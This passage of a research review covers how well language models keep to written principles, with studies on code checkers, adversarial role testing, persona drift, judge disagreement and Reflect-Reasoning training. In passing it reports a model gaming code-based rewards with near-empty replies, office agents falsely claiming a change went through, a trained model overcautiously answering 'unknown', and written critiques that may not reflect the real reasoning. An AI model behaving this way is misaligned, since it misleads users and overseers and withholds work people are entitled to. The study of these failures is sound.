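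Such training doesn't always carry over to new kinds of constraint. Yakovleva and colleagues trained their model on three kinds, including avoiding forbidden words. On requests with one constraint of those kinds, drafting, reviewing and revising raised accuracy from 85% to 96%. With other kinds, accuracy went from 93% to 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. In Roleplay-doh, counsellors write new principles for each patient, so a trained checker may be less helpful there.

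Code is better than any of these at checking things that can be counted. A program needs no training, takes very little compute and isn't biased towards its own drafts. It would have caught the hashtags that four models put in a post that was supposed to have none. In the example of the nurse who can't sleep, a program could count the sentences and search for the word "insomnia". It would have to avoid treating full stops in abbreviations as the ends of sentences, and a model would still have to recognise clinical terms that nobody had listed.

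Counsellors could make more principles countable by writing "no more than 20 words" instead of "be concise". But many principles can't be turned into numbers. For example, no program can decide whether a patient sounds sceptical. Only 6.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct belonged to the 25 types that IFEval checks by program, although a purpose-built program could cover others.

A program also checks only what it is written to count. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rewards based only on code checks, and its median response shrank from 114 words to 18. Some responses met every constraint without answering the question. A single rewrite puts far less pressure on a model than training does, but a reply of "Fine." would still pass a sentence limit and a list of forbidden words. The checker therefore also needs to include a question about whether the patient has answered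 the counsellor.

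## Do models trained to reason about principles still need the separate steps?

Principle-adherence prompting adds two calls to every reply because GPT-4 often failed to follow its principles in a single pass. In late 2026 a deployer can avoid those calls either by using a newer model and trusting its first response, or by using a model trained to draft, critique and revise in one generation.

### How well do newer models follow principles in a single pass?

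Whether these models still need the separate steps depends heavily on what the principles demand. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) gave three models system prompts for five roles, with four principles per role. The roles were a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, a villain in a game, and an agent that updates customer records. Each model held 240 eight-turn conversations per role. GPT-5 mini played the users and judged every reply against every principle.

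The method borrows from fuzzing, in which software testers run a program on many generated inputs to find the ones that break it. GPT-5 mini invented users whose goals conflicted with a principle, such as a student with a calculus quiz in a few minutes. These users covered 16 kinds of behaviour, and as the test went on, more of the conversations used variations of users who had already caused a breach. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one clear breach, for six of the 20 principles.

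| Role and principle | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor: never give the full solution | 83.6% | 27.8% | 40.8% |
| Tutor: keep student information confidential | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adviser: fiduciary duty to the client | 37.3% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Interviewer: keep to a structured assessment | 81.1% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| Villain: stay in character | 4.0% | 19.7% | 73.0% |
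| Villain: respect the player's safety signals | 58.0% | 62.4% | 3.8% |

Ghate and colleagues found that most failures came where a principle required the model to withhold something the user wanted. The tutor began its response to the quiz with "Let's walk through two specific examples" and then solved them. Many of the counsellors' principles also require withholding, because a patient who reveals little is not giving the trainee what they want. The villain example shows that a model's training can also have the opposite effect. Qwen and Gemma often stayed in the role after the player had signalled distress, while Claude Haiku usually dropped it.

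The failures also tended to recur. When the researchers varied the scenarios in which Claude Haiku's villain had clearly breached a principle, the villain breached the same principle again in 86% of the new conversations. Generating another draft is unlikely to fix a recurring failure, so it is a better candidate for critique.

These rates are far higher than a deployer should expect from ordinary users, because the search looked for difficult ones. The researchers also ran the models with minimal reasoning, and none of the three was among the strongest of 2026. Counting whole conversations raises the figures further. If breaches were independent, a model that breached a principle in only 4% of its replies would do so at least once in

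1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 28%

of eight-turn conversations, which is Gemma's rate as a tutor.

Stronger models do better on constraints that don't oppose the user, but they can drop these constraints as a conversation goes on. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 kept to earlier constraints in 94.4% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.4%. In one scenario, Claude wrote as a formal Victorian correspondent for eight turns, as instructed, then answered an emotional message with "That's a great point!" The same pattern accounted for 71% of the sampled role failures, which matters for simulated patients because counselling is full of emotional messages. In spoken role-play, *RoleBreak* (2026) found that even the strongest system first broke its persona at turn 10.4 on average. For comparison, the conversations in the Roleplay-doh pilot had about 17 replies.

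All such figures depend on the judge. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which studies constraints that models can restate but still break, GPT-5.4's rate was 7.9% with a Claude Opus judge and 42.1% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that no automatic evaluator of policy compliance matched people's labels better than a rule that always answered "compliant". It recommends turning each policy clause into a separate check on individual events, which is close to what Roleplay-doh does with principles.

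### What the strongest models still get wrong

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including the leading ones of October 2026, on 41 office tasks in a simulated company. The best four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed a violation in 22–24% of their runs. The most common violation was a false claim, typically the agent telling a customer that a change had gone through when the system had refused it.

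Most of the tasks had no rules about conduct, so this is weak evidence about adherence. Sadon and colleagues classed only 13 of the 2,304 completed runs as cases where the model did something forbidden by a policy it had read, although some of the 249 runs that disclosed sensitive data may also have broken a stated rule. The strongest models' failures here look more like the pilot's greeting in mid-conversation, a fault that nobody had thought to forbid. In one task, following the written instruction was itself a violation, because it told the agent to assure a customer that engineers were working on a fault they had decided not to fix.

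Many newer models can also reason before they answer, which might make a separate check unnecessary. Reasoning helped in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but it does not always help. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered the pass rate by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but 10–20% of the requests switched between passing and failing. The models got better at requirements that need planning, such as counts and overall structure, and worse at those that call for an exact local form.

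### How Reflect-Reasoning trains the checking itself

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues trained models specifically to check their drafts against whatever principles the prompt contains. In a single generation, the model writes a draft, briefly assesses which principles the draft breaks, upholds only weakly or doesn't need to follow, and then writes KEEP or REVISE. After REVISE, it adds a critique and a new response. In one example, the draft is a two-sentence refusal of a request connected with separatist activities. In its assessment, the model accepts the refusal but criticizes it for offering no lawful alternative, and the revision suggests community forums and educational campaigns.

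The researchers drew 125 training principles from surveys of what people want from AI and held back 16 others from the same surveys for testing. Every training prompt came with a random selection of 8 to 15 principles, so the model couldn't succeed by learning one fixed list, as QA-LIGN's model could.

The training has two phases:

1. The model learns the format. It writes a draft for each prompt, and the larger GPT-4.1 makes the keep-or-revise decision and writes the critique and revision. The researchers join these pieces into one text and fine-tune the model on the results. They discard some KEEP examples so that two-thirds of the texts contain a revision.
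2. The model learns to do it well, through reinforcement learning. It writes four complete attempts at each prompt, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The scoring in the second phase has to prevent an obvious trick. If the model earned points only for improving its draft, it could write a bad draft and then fix it. An LLM judge therefore makes two comparisons, each worth +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. It compares the new draft with the response of the original, untrained model, and it compares the revision with the new draft. An attempt that wins both gets a bonus of 2. With equal weights, these parts of the score add up as follows:

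| Attempt | Draft | Revision | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft worse than the original model's, then improved | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft as good as the original model's, then improved | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Better draft, kept | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Better draft, then improved further | +1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |

The trick adds no points. The full score also includes points for correct formatting and for ranking high among the four attempts, minus a small penalty for output beyond 512 tokens. Bell and colleagues weight each part, so real totals differ.

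The table also suggests that training discouraged models from keeping drafts, since keeping a good draft earns much less than improving it. The four trained models whose rates Bell and colleagues list revised 91–100% of the time. Part of the reason may be that the test prompts were fairly adversarial, but Qwen revised every draft, so its keep-or-revise step no longer had any effect.

### Better reasoning or more revision?

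Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained models' responses with those of the original models, and ties counted as half a win. On the held-out principles, the five trained models won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons against the original models with single-pass prompting, and 66.8–86.9% against the original models with the prompted steps, an adapted version of *Reflect*.

A trained model could win only because it revises more often, so Bell and colleagues repeated the second comparison using only the prompts for which both versions had revised their responses.

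| Model | Wins against prompted steps, all prompts | Wins when both revised | Prompted version's revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% | not given |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% | 21.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% | 98.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% | 46.5% |

Mistral gives the clearest evidence that training improves the revisions themselves, because it revised nearly everything with or without training and the trained version still won by a wide margin. For the two Olmo models, the advantage shrank so much that it could be due to chance. Much of their gain, and of Qwen's, came from revising drafts that the prompted version had kept. A deployer might get some of that gain by telling the prompted version to revise more readily, but Bell and colleagues didn't test this.

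With only the first phase, Tulu won 64.4% of comparisons against the prompted steps. Adding the second phase with the original Tulu as judge raised this to 79.7%, and using a stronger judge instead raised it to 86.9%. So a small model's own verdicts were good enough to train on, although GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques for the first phase.

### Violations

A response can win a comparison even when neither response breaks a principle, so violation rates are a separate test. The table shows the change in the trained models' violation rates, in percentage points, compared first with single-pass prompting and then with the prompted steps. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

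| Model | General principles | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | −8.21*, −5.36* | −2.34*, −1.89* | −1.24*, −0.96* |
| Olmo 3 7B | −5.28*, −3.45* | −0.45, −0.86 | −0.47, −0.17 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −4.58*, −3.56* | −0.04, −0.22 | −0.18, −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.69*, −2.65* | −3.04*, −1.43 | −1.29*, −1.05* |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | −1.26*, +0.34 | 0.00, −0.04 | +0.11, +0.12* |

Training clearly reduced violations of the general principles for every model, and reduced them more than the prompted steps did for every model except Qwen. In medicine and finance, only Tulu and Mistral improved significantly. After training, Qwen won 79.8% of its medical comparisons with the prompted steps without any measurable fall in violations, so the judge must have preferred its responses for some reason other than fewer violations.

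Three of the five models, Tulu and the two Olmos, were also versions that their developers would normally train further before release, and finished models may have less to gain.

Bell and colleagues left a third field, law, out of their main results because they couldn't validate the judge there. According to that judge, the trained Qwen beat the prompted steps in only 12.0% of comparisons on a set of 12 legal principles, but in 47.3% on the full set of 53. Human raters preferred the trained model's legal responses, but they saw only a small sample.

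The training also made one model overcautious. On BBQ, a test of social bias, some questions contain enough information to identify the right person and others don't. With principles against stereotyping in the prompt, the original model answered 48.8% of the answerable questions correctly and the trained model 5.4%. The trained model scored lower because it nearly always replied that the answer was unknown, even though one of the principles was to base answers on the given context. *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, 2025) found a milder form of this when using only a prompt to get a draft, critique and final answer in one generation. Truthfulness improved by 6.12%, but bias detection performance fell by 6.10% as models gave up conclusions that the context supported.

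### Do people agree with the judge?

Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to compare responses under the same principles. In each main field, the majority of raters preferred the trained model to single-pass prompting for at least 92% of items, and the judge nearly always agreed with them. The results are less clear when the trained model is compared with the prompted steps.

| Trained model against prompted steps | Wins, individual people | Wins, LLM judge | Judge agrees with human majority |
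|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 69.9% | 83.7% | 60.7% |
| Medicine | 69.1% | 89.5% | 55.6% |
| Finance | 56.9% | 85.0% | 46.7% |

People also preferred the trained model, but by much less, and in finance the margin could be chance. The agreement is no better than two unrelated raters would reach. On the general principles, the judge favoured the trained model for 84% of the items and the human majority did so for 77%. Leaving ties aside, two raters with those habits would agree on

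0.84 × 0.77 + 0.16 × 0.23 ≈ 68%

of items by chance alone. The judge therefore seems to be right about which method is better on average and poor at picking out the particular responses in which it is better. The win rates of 66.8–86.9% are probably too high.

### What the trained version costs

| Tokens per prompt | Read | Written | Total | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass prompting | 724 | 238 | 961 | 238 |
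| Trained model | 724 | 1,424 | 2,148 | 568 |
| Prompted steps | 2,682 | 805 | 3,487 | 284 |

The trained model uses about 40% fewer tokens than the prompted steps because it reads the principles and the draft once instead of in every call. But it writes more, and written tokens usually cost more than read ones. If a written token costs *k* times as much as a read token, the two methods cost the same when

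724 + 1,424*k* = 2,682 + 805*k*,

which gives *k* ≈ 3.2. Above that ratio, the trained model is the more expensive of the two.

The trained model's final responses are also twice as long on average as those from the prompted steps. Qwen's were 163% longer and Mistral's 41% longer. Judges often favour long answers, so Bell and colleagues looked separately at cases where both versions had revised and the trained model's response was no longer than the other. The trained versions of Tulu and Mistral still won about three-quarters of these. Olmo 3 7B won 45.2%, and the two larger models produced too few such cases to test. For a simulated patient, the extra length would be a fault, since many counsellors asked for concise replies. A developer could strengthen the length penalty, but would have to retrain the model.

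### Who can use which?

Training requires access to a model's weights, and Bell and colleagues used four graphics processors to train models of up to 32 billion parameters. Prompted steps work on any model that a deployer can call, including the strongest commercial ones. Since a stronger model answering in a single pass can beat a weaker one whose responses are checked, a deployer shouldn't give up a leading model just to use a small one trained this way. Bell and colleagues compared each trained model only with other versions of the same model, so they don't show how a trained 8-billion-parameter model would compare with a leading commercial model given the same principles in its prompt.

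However, this work only has to be done once. After one organisation has trained and released such a model, a counsellor could use it by writing principles in the system prompt, with no extra calls to set up. This is the main advantage over fine-tuning on one constitution. The trained Olmo 3 7B won 77.1% of comparisons on the general principles and 59.0% in finance against a model that Bell and colleagues trained with the Constitutional AI method, which also had the principles in its prompt.

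Separate calls let the deployer replace the checker, which a single generation doesn't. In Reflect-Reasoning, the model that wrote the draft also judges it, so it may miss its own errors, and no program can count the sentences before the rewrite. A deployer could still check the final response with code or another model. *PolicyGuard* (2026) argues that a policy in the system prompt isn't enough by itself for agents that change company records, and that they should have an outside check.

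### Is the critique a faithful record?

Both methods produce a written critique. Bell and colleagues think deployers can use it to audit how a model applied its principles, but they warn that the final response may not follow from the reasoning written before it.

One reason for that warning is that the critique earns points only for being in the right format, while the judge compares drafts and final responses. A critique that invents a fault scores as well as an accurate one if the revision is good. After training, Qwen's critiques averaged 137 tokens, down from 488 in the prompted version, while its revisions grew from 655 tokens to 1,297. The model was evidently doing less of the work in its critiques, though that doesn't prove they are unfaithful.

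Research on ordinary reasoning gives another reason for caution. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined how four open models decide whether to answer a risky request. When the models continued from only the first fifth of their written reasoning, they nearly always reached the same decision, so most of the remaining text justified a choice already made. Switching reasoning off left the decision unchanged for 70–97% of requests.

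A critique of a draft is easier to check than reasoning of that kind, because a reader can see whether the draft has the stated fault and whether the revision removes it. But the reader can't see whether the critique caused the change. The direct test is to remove the critique and see whether the revision gets worse. *Refining Over Resampling* found that revisions on reasoning problems did get worse in most settings. In Constitutional AI, though, large models revised almost as well without a critique. Bell and colleagues didn't run this test on their trained models, so an auditor should treat the critique as a list of claims to check against the draft and the revision.

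### Setting priorities

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models have no explicit way to rank principles, whereas deployers of the original *Reflect* can use its scores to treat some principles more strictly than others. Ranking matters when principles conflict, as two of the held-out principles could if a child asked about violence. One requires responses to be "open and honest" and to go along with the conversation "without filter", while the other requires age-appropriate content.

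The judge settles such conflicts during training. Its instructions say to prefer a response that avoids violating "an important principle", but they don't specify which principles are important. The model learns from the judge's decisions, so anyone who deploys it also adopts the judge's unwritten priorities.

A deployer could try stating the principles' order of priority in the prompt. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested models on conflicting instructions with declared ranks. Turning on ordinary reasoning made 9 of 12 Qwen models follow the declared order more often, by up to 26 percentage points. Nobody has tried this with Reflect-Reasoning, whose training prompts tell the model to conform to all of its principles and never rank one above another.
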